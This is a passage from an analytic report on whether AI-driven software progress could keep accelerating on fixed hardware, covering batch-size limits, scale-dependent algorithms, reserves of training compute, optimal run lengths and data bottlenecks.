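The first limit is gradual. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that using ten times as many chips as a run can fully use typically halves each chip's output, so the run still goes about five times as fast. Better connections between chips would also raise this limit. The limits could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100, which would change the run lengths by the same factor.

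The largest uncertainty in 2024 was how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed it rises with the sixth root of training compute. They also tried a cube root, which they considered optimistic, and this raised the point where H100s lose efficiency from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

Later research points to something in between. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) gives the standard finding that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. In a run that divides its compute well between model size and data, it therefore grows with the fourth root of training compute. The paper also finds that the critical size rises during a run, so engineers can use larger batches later. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a similar fit, in which the critical size in tokens is 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026)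 proposes a scaling law that counts steps and batch size separately and also matches earlier findings on the critical batch size.

For a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the fit in *Power Lines* implies a critical batch of about 116 million tokens, 29 times the 4 million that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used in their simple formula. A batch that large would raise the limits about 800-fold and allow much shorter runs. But the fit comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so applying it to a run of this size is a very long extrapolation.

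A shortage of fresh data would have the opposite effect. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on the same text and found that smaller batches worked better, probably because their noise stops a model from just memorising the text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch size was about 262,000 tokens, roughly a third to a fifth of what the usual rules recommend. Larger batches still produced better models when training time was short. With four times as long to train, a small batch on 16 chips produced a better model than a large batch on 64.

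Training with small batches takes many steps, which makes runs long. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Getting nearly everything out of that text would take 214 passes and 340 million steps, or 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Dividing the model among eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times as fast, but it would still take six years, and dividing the model further would not speed it up. Min warns that the example goes far beyond the measured range, and a company in a hurry would stop much sooner and accept a slightly worse model. But the example shows that a company short of data would gain most from long runs just when it wanted short ones. Synthetic data could ease this conflict if AI can produce enough text worth learning from.

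The example also suggests that the theoretical limits are optimistic. Each step takes at least 0.56 seconds, while the delays that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume would allow a step in under 4 milliseconds, more than 100 times as fast.

Ord expects training time to reach a floor eventually. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated what happens if every improvement takes a fixed time to feed back into research. Software never becomes infinite in finite time, but growth still accelerates if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r during each delay. With r at 1.2 and a delay of three months, the number of orders of magnitude gained would eventually double every year, and with a delay of one week, about every four weeks. Progress could therefore be explosive even with a floor on training time, until it reached another limit.

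### Progress without a new training run

Some improvements do not require a new model. Engineers can fine-tune an existing one, give it better tools and prompts, or reduce the computation it needs. Davidson considers his spreadsheet that leaves out retraining appropriate for most of these gains, so real progress would probably fall between the results of his two spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues also think that repeatedly improving the same model could be a way to avoid long training runs, but they find it unclear how far this can go.

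More efficient inference speeds up progress only modestly. In the earlier example of OpenAI's chips, GPT-5.6 Sol's efficiency gains allowed about 44% more AI researchers, which would make progress 12% faster if p is 0.3. Even the tenfold gain possible with perfect code would only double the pace.

Chan and colleagues cite a much larger estimate, but it measures the fall in the price of reaching a given level of performance, which is between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Another part comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and companies had to train those smaller models before they could lower the price.

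Fine-tuning and better tools could matter more, but nobody has published a good measure of what they now contribute. The factor of 1.45 that Davidson and Houlden use for such improvements implies that they account for about 31% of total returns. That share of their final estimate of 1.2 is about 0.4. If that is right, fine-tuning and better tools would keep progress going during a long training run but could not sustain acceleration by themselves.

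That factor dates from 2025, and companies have since put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. If most progress now comes from this later stage, a company can improve its AI researchers many times between main training runs. But reinforcement learning takes time too, because a model has to finish a task before it can learn from the result. An attempt at a short coding problem may take minutes, and a company can run thousands at once. If the task is a research project with week-long experiments, each round of learning takes at least a week, however many chips the company has.

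## Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Even when a company has time to train a new model, a better method may save much less compute than its inventors hoped, because the saving can depend on the size of the training run. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where it brought little benefit because memory was not a major constraint. It became important once models grew large enough to run short of memory. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped models of all sizes.

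If most important methods, like multi-query attention, pay off only at large scale, then much of the software progress researchers have measured depended on growing hardware. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could keep discovering methods but gain little from them.

### Retraining old and new designs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training an older and a newer kind of language model at several small sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The older kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The newer kind, the transformer, can compare each token directly with earlier ones. All the models learned from the same web text, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

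They compared the designs by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and they put this part at 1.9. The rest falls as training compute grows:

loss − 1.9 = a × T^(−b)

The exponent b was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens as runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives an LSTM-to-transformer compute ratio of about 77.

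With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that leading training runs have grown 4.2-fold a year. If a company scaled up the same transformer design at that rate, its advantage over the LSTM would grow about 1.7-fold a year, even though its software would be no better than the year before.

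The second change whose benefit depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most additional compute for larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

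Most other changes brought small gains that did not grow with scale. The table gives the savings for a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Reduction in compute for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each step inside a layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer way of adjusting the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
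| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05-fold |

Even these figures overstate the combined gain. Multiplying all of them except the one for AdamW gives an expected gain of 3.55-fold over a transformer with 2017 features, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing one part at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

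### Fast progress at the frontier, slow progress in small runs

For the largest runs, all the changes from 2012 to 2023 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the reduction was only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite somewhat higher annual rates from the same study. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to allow for fixed hardware. The ratio between the two annual rates, on a log scale, suggests a factor of about 0.4 instead, which would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

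That correction is probably too large, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny run. A company that automates its research will have a large stock of chips, and every scale-dependent method known today will already provide an advantage on them. A company able to train at the 2023 scale since 2012 would have gained the full 3,360-fold from the same discoveries, mostly in one leap when it adopted the transformer. Fixed hardware only prevents further growth in the advantage of old methods and access to new ones that need a still larger run.

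The 3,360-fold figure is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. With the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain falls to 485-fold if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25% larger.

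The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly tried to do the same for LSTMs. Small choices can matter a great deal. For example, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. With better settings at every size, the gap between LSTMs and transformers could be narrower or grow more slowly.

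The study may understate the importance of scale in one respect. It credits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with a constant twofold saving taken from earlier papers. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought researcher James Tillman cites two papers that estimate larger savings, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers, the saving grows with compute.

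### How much of the progress came from data

The experiments left out improvements in training data and in the later stages of training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process would amount to about a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to explain by differences in design alone. Better data can bring large savings. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute. (The saving is smaller if the compute used to train BERT counts as well.)

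Ho also observes that AI became more capable in the year before his February 2026 article, although training compute had not grown much. Scale-dependent methods do not explain this progress well, because their advantage grows only when training runs do. If data accounts for most of the recent progress, a company with fixed hardware could let its AI researchers write better training material and build better practice tasks, and the LSTM experiments would reveal little about how much that could improve AI.

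Gains from data and post-training may also depend on scale. Tillman thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers works much better in large models. A model has to succeed some of the time before it can learn from its successes, and several papers report that small models stop improving much sooner, but he has no measurement like the one for transformers. He also cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps less as compute grows, until using all the data is best. A company's small test could therefore understate or overstate how well a method works at large scale.

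Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to think, even though he now believes software improves faster than is usually estimated. He gives roughly a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year.

### Two models of software and scale

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues contrasts two simple models of how software and training compute combine. The usual one equates capability with effective compute:

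capability = A × T

The other is an extreme case of dependence on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Software improvements count in full until A reaches T. After that, they add nothing unless the company enlarges its training run. In the table, T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000, and then the run becomes ten times as large.

| Software, A | Training compute, T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
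|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two models agree until A reaches 100. After that, capability in the second model stays at 10,000 while researchers make the software ten times better. On fixed hardware, the feedback loop would stop there, because better training methods would no longer produce better AI researchers.

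The larger run then raises capability a hundredfold in the second model, compared with tenfold in the first. Half of the hundredfold gain, in orders of magnitude, comes from the additional compute and half from methods that the company had already found but could not use. The gain from those methods comes only once, so if the company made the run ten times larger again without improving its software, capability would rise only tenfold.

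The two models are hard to tell apart using historical data, because T kept growing and both models predict identical capabilities as long as T stays ahead of A. An economist who fitted the first model to those years would find steady software progress and expect it to continue even after T stopped growing.

No real method behaves as sharply as the second model implies. The transformer already needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM in very small runs, and its advantage grew gradually as runs got larger. With a mixture of such methods, progress on fixed hardware would slow over several orders of magnitude rather than stop suddenly.

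### Would researchers find different methods on fixed hardware?

Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because runs were getting larger, an effect economists call directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which people know how to build superintelligence but lack the chips. They suggest that the real world looks different partly because people with little compute have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to check them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for methods that make better use of the runs they could still do, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

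The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence that people who try hard to improve a small training run can improve it a lot. Its contestants, who always use the same number of chips, made training about five times as fast each year, compared with 1.3 times a year for small runs in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

However, some of the contestants' gains came from faster code, which can only be sped up so far, and the contest's first entries left plenty of room for improvement. The contest also rewards reaching an old standard with less compute, while AI researchers in a software intelligence explosion would have to reach new levels of capability with the same compute. The methods that worked in the contest may not help them do that.

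Directed technical change also requires that good methods exist for the available scale. Ho doubts they are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but he accepts that a very large and capable AI workforce might find them. His argument is weaker if people have not been looking. While compute was growing more than fourfold a year, a leading company had little reason to spend years perfecting training runs of a size it would soon outgrow.

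Tillman pictures methods as grouped into a series of pools, each of which opens when training runs reach a certain size. On this view, if compute stops growing, researchers gradually use up the pools already open. But the view also implies that the past is a poor guide to what each pool contains. A company that began automated research with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have used at 10²⁷. Tillman therefore thinks dependence on scale can support arguments both for and against a software intelligence explosion.

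### Automated researchers with small experiment budgets

Scale also affects which methods researchers notice. Tillman explains that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a large run today, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. In a small run, a new method competes with an old one that people have spent years tuning, so a modest advantage is easy to miss. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Tillman and Tom Davidson, applies this concern to automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

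Suppose that a new method's advantage grows as fast as the transformer's, by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, but that it overtakes existing methods only at 10²⁵ FLOP. In a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, it would need about one-fifteenth as much compute as they do. Now suppose that 100,000 automated researchers share 10²⁸ FLOP for experiments equally, so each has 10²³ FLOP. A researcher who used that entire share on one test would find that the new method needed 6 times as much compute as existing ones, and would probably abandon it.

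A more careful researcher could run several smaller tests and look at the trend. At 10²¹ FLOP the method would need about 35 times as much compute as its rivals, and at 10²² about 15 times. The shrinking gap would suggest that the method would eventually need less compute than its rivals. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, expects researchers to rely on this kind of extrapolation. A company could also pool its researchers' budgets to test the most promising ideas at a larger scale.

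Sources disagree about whether researchers could have discovered such methods in small tests. Josephson argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on LessWrong replies that researchers first developed the three largest advances Josephson identifies at tiny scale. The versions in use today may have required larger experiments, but the commenter thinks careful analysis of small ones might have been enough. Both could be right, since researchers may need a large model to see how valuable an idea is even if it works in a small one.

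Extrapolation solves only the problem of finding the method. If the method's advantage appears only at 10³⁰ FLOP and the company's chips allow a run of 10²⁸, even a perfect forecast would not make its AI researchers more capable. The company would have to get enough compute for a larger run or look for another method.

### What would show which view is right

The most direct evidence would come from repeating the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger models. A company could take the best training recipe from each of several years, including the data and the later stages of training, and use each one to train models at 10¹⁹, 10²¹, 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. If newer recipes save the same proportion of compute at every size, capability behaves like A × T. If the savings appear mainly in the largest runs, past progress depended on scale. *The software intelligence explosion debate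 needs experiments* also proposes isolating the contribution of data, which a company could do by using the same text with every recipe.

Those results would still not show whether researchers could have found other methods on fixed hardware. To learn that, a company would have to fix the size of the training run before the search began. It could ask teams of AI agents to produce the best possible model with 10²¹ FLOP, give them ample labour and experiment compute, and record how much each further month of work improved the model. Steady gains would support the view that research adapts to the available hardware. If the gains stopped, and the same teams immediately found more when the company allowed runs of 10²² FLOP, the limit would be the scale itself.

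A cheaper test would compare organisations that already train models at different scales. Academic laboratories and companies with few chips have worked for years on runs far below the frontier. If their methods have improved small runs nearly as fast as leading companies have improved large ones, a halt in compute growth would matter less than the LSTM experiments suggest. The comparison would have to exclude models trained on the outputs of larger ones, because those models benefit from other organisations' large training runs.

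## What very large training runs add, and when that reserve runs out

A company that cannot get new chips can still enlarge a training run by giving it more of the chips it already has or by letting it last longer. The larger run produces a more capable model even if the software stays the same, and it can use methods that help only at that scale. AI companies have a sizeable reserve for larger runs because they normally use most of their research chips for other work. They can use this reserve only once, because after a run has taken every available chip for as long as is worthwhile, the next run cannot be larger without new hardware.

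### What determines the size of a run

The compute in a training run is the product of five factors:

T = chips owned × share used × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of the current scale of training runs. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on 100,000 chips in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

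| Factor | Astra, roughly | How far it could rise without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 650,000 | Not at all, unless companies pool their chips |
| Share used for the run | 15% | To 100% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 1.5- to 2-fold, with less precise arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 35% | Less than threefold, even in theory |
| Duration | 105 days | As long as the company is willing to wait |

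The number of chips comes from dividing the 1.9 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 by an assumed 3 kilowatts or so for each chip and its cooling. The peak speed is that of an Nvidia GB200, and the utilisation is a guess. Multiplying the factors gives about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. Astra's run was probably larger, though it would have been smaller if utilisation was only 20%.

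*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Better code could raise both figures. But faster code and less precise arithmetic are software improvements, and analysts who count them in A should not count them again as part of the reserve. The remaining parts of the reserve are the share of chips used, the duration of the run and the pooling of several companies' chips.

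### What the other research chips do

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown investors. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted the full $2 billion in 2024. Of the resulting $5 billion, the final runs of released models cost about $500 million.

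Most of the $500 million went on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that the model's training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about $400 million, but the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% and 24% of the total, so the one-tenth share is a rough estimate.

Denain and Wu found comparable shares at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent and 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works elsewhere, but only MiniMax fits that expectation.

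Chips' idle time between experiments does not shrink the reserve, because chips that a company moved into a final run would be as busy as the others in that run.

Companies run so many experiments partly to avoid wasting a large training run. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas considers experiments essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. For a while, better software let OpenAI make its runs smaller. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had previously increased compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Research compute kept growing in the meantime, which left room for training runs to catch up quickly.

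AI companies may now be drawing on this reserve. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, though he gave no date. The training run would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, more than 60% of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity is growing, so much of the increase in the size of its training runs would come from new chips and only some from the reserve.

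### How large the reserve is

Suppose a final training run normally uses 10% of a company's research chips for three months. Using all the research chips would make the run 10 times as large. Extending it to six months would double its size, and pooling the chips of three equal companies would triple it. Together, these steps would make the run 60 times as large, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

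The factor of 10 is generous, because Epoch AI's tenth is a share of a whole year's compute, and a four-month run takes a larger share of the chips while it runs. At $2 an hour, $5 billion pays for about 285,000 H100s for a year. The GPT-4.5 run used perhaps 63,000, or 22%, so using all the research chips would have made it only 4.5 times as large. If OpenAI gives half its chips to research, Astra's run took about 31% of the research chips, which leaves a factor of 3.3. Multiplying these factors by two for the doubled duration and by three for the three companies gives a reserve of 20- to 30-fold, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude.

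A company could double the size of the run again by using the chips that serve customers, if it was willing to lose the revenue. Pooling chips across companies would require a merger, a government project or an unusual agreement between rivals, and the companies would have to connect chips in distant data centres. Without pooling, the reserve is only 7- to 20-fold.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 60-fold increase equals about 1.8 years of progress and a 25-fold increase about 1.4 years. Training compute alone has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If companies continued that growth without any new chips, they would use up even a 60-fold reserve in two and a half years.

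The relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index gives an estimate of how much capability the reserve would add. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 60 times the compute would add about 27 points. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the reserve would again be worth almost two years of progress.

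That slope is probably too steep for this purpose because it comes from comparing different models. Models with more compute tend to be newer and to have better software too, so some of the gain attributed to compute comes from software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, where the training recipe stays the same. On the paper's own capability scale, each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds 0.168. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version. Epoch AI fixes the same two models at 150 and 130 points on its index, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 11 index points.

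| | Tenfold compute | 25-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope across all models | 15 points | 21 | 27 |
| Slope within model families | 9–11 points | 13–16 | 16–20 |

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. The full reserve would therefore add at least as much as OpenAI gained between those two models in about a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 16 to 27 points would make the horizon 10 to 40 times as long. The lower slope also has weaknesses, because it rests on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, none of them reasoning models, whose individual slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20.

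A larger training run makes the AI researchers better without using up any ideas, whereas each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. If 60 times the training compute is worth 60 times the research labour, after allowing for the higher cost of running a larger model, software progress becomes 60^0.3, or 3.4, times as fast in Davidson and Houlden's equation. The larger run does not change r, so it cannot turn a slowdown into self-sustaining acceleration. But if r is 0.8, the pace falls by only 5% with each doubling of software, so the gain would last about 24 doublings.

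The company would have to keep training at the larger scale to retain that advantage. If it went back to runs of the old size, its next model would benefit from newer software but not from the additional compute.

### How long a run should last

A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier and therefore with older software. Suppose that software efficiency grows at a constant rate g, and that engineers fix the software when the run begins. If the model has to be ready by a certain date, a run of length d begins when software efficiency is lower by a factor of e^(−gd). Effective compute at the deadline is then proportional to

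d × e^(−gd)

The derivative of this expression is (1 − gd) × e^(−gd), which is zero when d = 1/g. An extra day of computation therefore adds more than a day of software progress only in runs shorter than 1/g.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor, so it is 2.3 if software becomes ten times as efficient each year. The last two columns of the table compare a 180-day run with a 90-day run that uses the same chips and finishes on the same date.

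| Yearly improvement in software | Best length, software fixed at the start | Gain from 180 days, software fixed at the start | Gain from 180 days, software updated daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 10 months | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Tenfold | 5 months | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 53 days | 0.36-fold (a loss) | 1.2-fold |

Doubling the duration therefore brings the full factor of 2 only if software does not improve. If software improves 1,000-fold a year, a company with the generous reserve described above should keep the run at 90 days and gain 30-fold from using more chips, because extending the run to 180 days would cut that gain to 11-fold.

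Fast software progress also shortens the useful life of a model from a very large run. A run with 30 times the usual number of chips produces a model that ordinary runs can match once software is 30 times better. That takes almost three years if software improves 3.3-fold a year, 18 months if it improves tenfold, and six months if it improves 1,000-fold. Very long and very large runs make most sense when software progress is slowing, for example because researchers have used up the easier improvements. A company might therefore do best to save its longest run for the end of a software intelligence explosion.

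The derivation comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which also counts improving hardware and rising budgets as reasons to wait. With hardware progress alone, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. Adding software progress cut it to 1.2 years, and adding budgets that grew as fast as they had in the past cut it to 6.5 months. The argument applies even to a company without a deadline, because a rival that starts later and finishes on the same day will have the better model. If the stock of chips is fixed, software progress is the only one of these reasons to wait that remains.

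The original calculation took its rate of software progress from image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. In July 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with yearly progress of threefold in software and 1.35-fold in hardware, and got a limit on training time of about 9 months. It also found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027.

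Astra's training run of 90 to 120 days does not fit that trend, since GPT-4.5's had already taken 90 to 165 days in 2024. Faster software progress is one possible explanation. If software at Anthropic has been improving 2.8 times as fast since October 2025, as METR's findings may imply, the yearly gain is about 25-fold and the best run length is 3.7 months. OpenAI may have seen a similar acceleration, but a single reported run is weak evidence.

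Engineers can update the software during a training run. They can save the weights, change the training method or the hardware, and continue. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a company able to add chips during a run no longer has to wait for a larger budget. In an analysis added in May 2026, they find that the best run length is 10.2 months when a company can add chips but cannot change the software.

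If every software improvement could go straight into a run in progress, there would be no penalty for starting early, and effective compute would be proportional to

(1 − e^(−gd)) / g

With daily software updates, a run's effective compute always rises with its length, d, but it levels off. Even an endless run would have only 2.7 times the effective compute of the best run with fixed software. At 1,000-fold yearly progress, the last 53 days would supply 63% of the endless run's total, because the software of earlier months was much worse. Real runs fall between daily updates and fixed software, since some new methods need a model with a different structure. Updates remove most of the reason to keep runs short, but they do not make very long runs valuable while software is improving quickly.

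### What a very large run costs

The main drawback of using research chips for training is that researchers can run fewer experiments. The table uses Davidson and Houlden's equation and assumes that all research chips outside the training run are available for experiments.

| Share of research chips in the training run | Size of the run | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.00 |
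| 50% | 5 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.52 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.26 |

Raising the share of chips used for the run from 50% to 90% less than doubles the size of the run, but it slows software progress by 38%. If a run using 90% of the company's chips lasts 90 days and software was improving tenfold a year, the company ends up with software 1.3 times worse than it would otherwise have had. If software was improving 1,000-fold a year, it ends up 2.3 times worse. Either loss is much smaller than the ninefold gain in compute. But the loss would be larger if labour cannot easily make up for missing experiments, and it would recur with every further run of that size.

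The new model would also take more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 60-fold increase in training compute makes the best model about 8 times as large, so the same chips would run about an eighth as many copies. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expected OpenAI to keep GPT-5 as its main model, and to restrict any bigger model through price or usage limits, until it had enough new servers for the bigger one. Training a smaller model on the large model's outputs would make up for some of the lost copies.

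A failed run is much more serious when it uses all of a company's chips. Sevilla and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its OPT model on 128 machines, it could not go more than a day or two without a failure that engineers had to repair by hand. Companies have since become better at handling broken hardware. A flaw in the training method is harder to guard against, because a run 60 times as large as any before it extends the method far beyond the scale at which anyone has tested it. At Astra's cost, such a run would use $30 billion to $60 billion worth of chip time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

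Even a run without technical failures can disappoint. Transformer cites Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better algorithms. Grok 4 does a little better in Ho and colleagues' scores, which place it 0.25 above Claude Opus 4. That is slightly more than their slope predicts if Grok 4 used about three times as much compute as Claude Opus 4, as Epoch AI's very rough estimates suggest. But Grok 4 scores below GPT-5, so a lead in software can outweigh a larger run.

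### Whether there is enough data

Larger runs also need more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with 60 times the compute needs about 8 times as much text. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028, new internet data will probably appear too slowly to sustain AI progress even at today's pace. Companies can train on the same text repeatedly, with diminishing benefits, or have AI produce new material.

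In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. He distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and coverage (the range of skills it demonstrates). He dismisses quantity as an obstacle because better software, by definition, reaches the same capability with less compute and data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

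Data quality is a harder problem. Companies can improve their data up to the level of the best human experts by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations or turning existing software into practice tasks. Beyond that level, AI has to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual. Davidson expects this to be slower but possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. He also expects it to slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months.

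Davidson's concern about coverage is that AI will have learned to do research from millions of pages that people wrote about today's methods, but no such body of writing will exist for the new methods AI invents. Current models learn poorly from a handful of papers, so the company will have to produce a lot of teaching material for each important invention until its models learn more efficiently. Davidson would be surprised if all these problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

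Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the opposing case. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile or coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the data needed to teach these skills does not exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. A model that learns more efficiently still cannot learn from data that nobody has collected. Reed expects the first attempts to collect this data to fail and the delays to total several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for AI companies, says the work depends on a few experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

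The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI companies can produce the missing data themselves. Davidson points out that they are unusually well placed to do so for AI research, because they can watch their models do the work, see where they fail and build exercises to match. Reed's objection is more persuasive for skills whose results take months to appear, such as managing a long research programme, because each training example takes that long to collect. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that data had not become a serious obstacle by late 2026, even though companies were already paying experts for much of it. But METR's measure covers tasks with easily checked answers, for which AI can produce good data most cheaply.

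Davidson's argument is also weaker for very large runs than for software progress. A company may not need more data if its software improves while the size of the run stays the same, but it does need more for a run 60 times as large. Davidson writes that shortages in the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

Generating the data would compete with the run for chips. Transformer mentions guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If that means a fifth of a company's research compute for a year, and a run 60 times larger needs 8 times as much data at the same compute per token, generating the data would occupy all the research chips of three pooled companies for about half a year. The run itself would take equally long.

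## How fast the supply of hardware can grow

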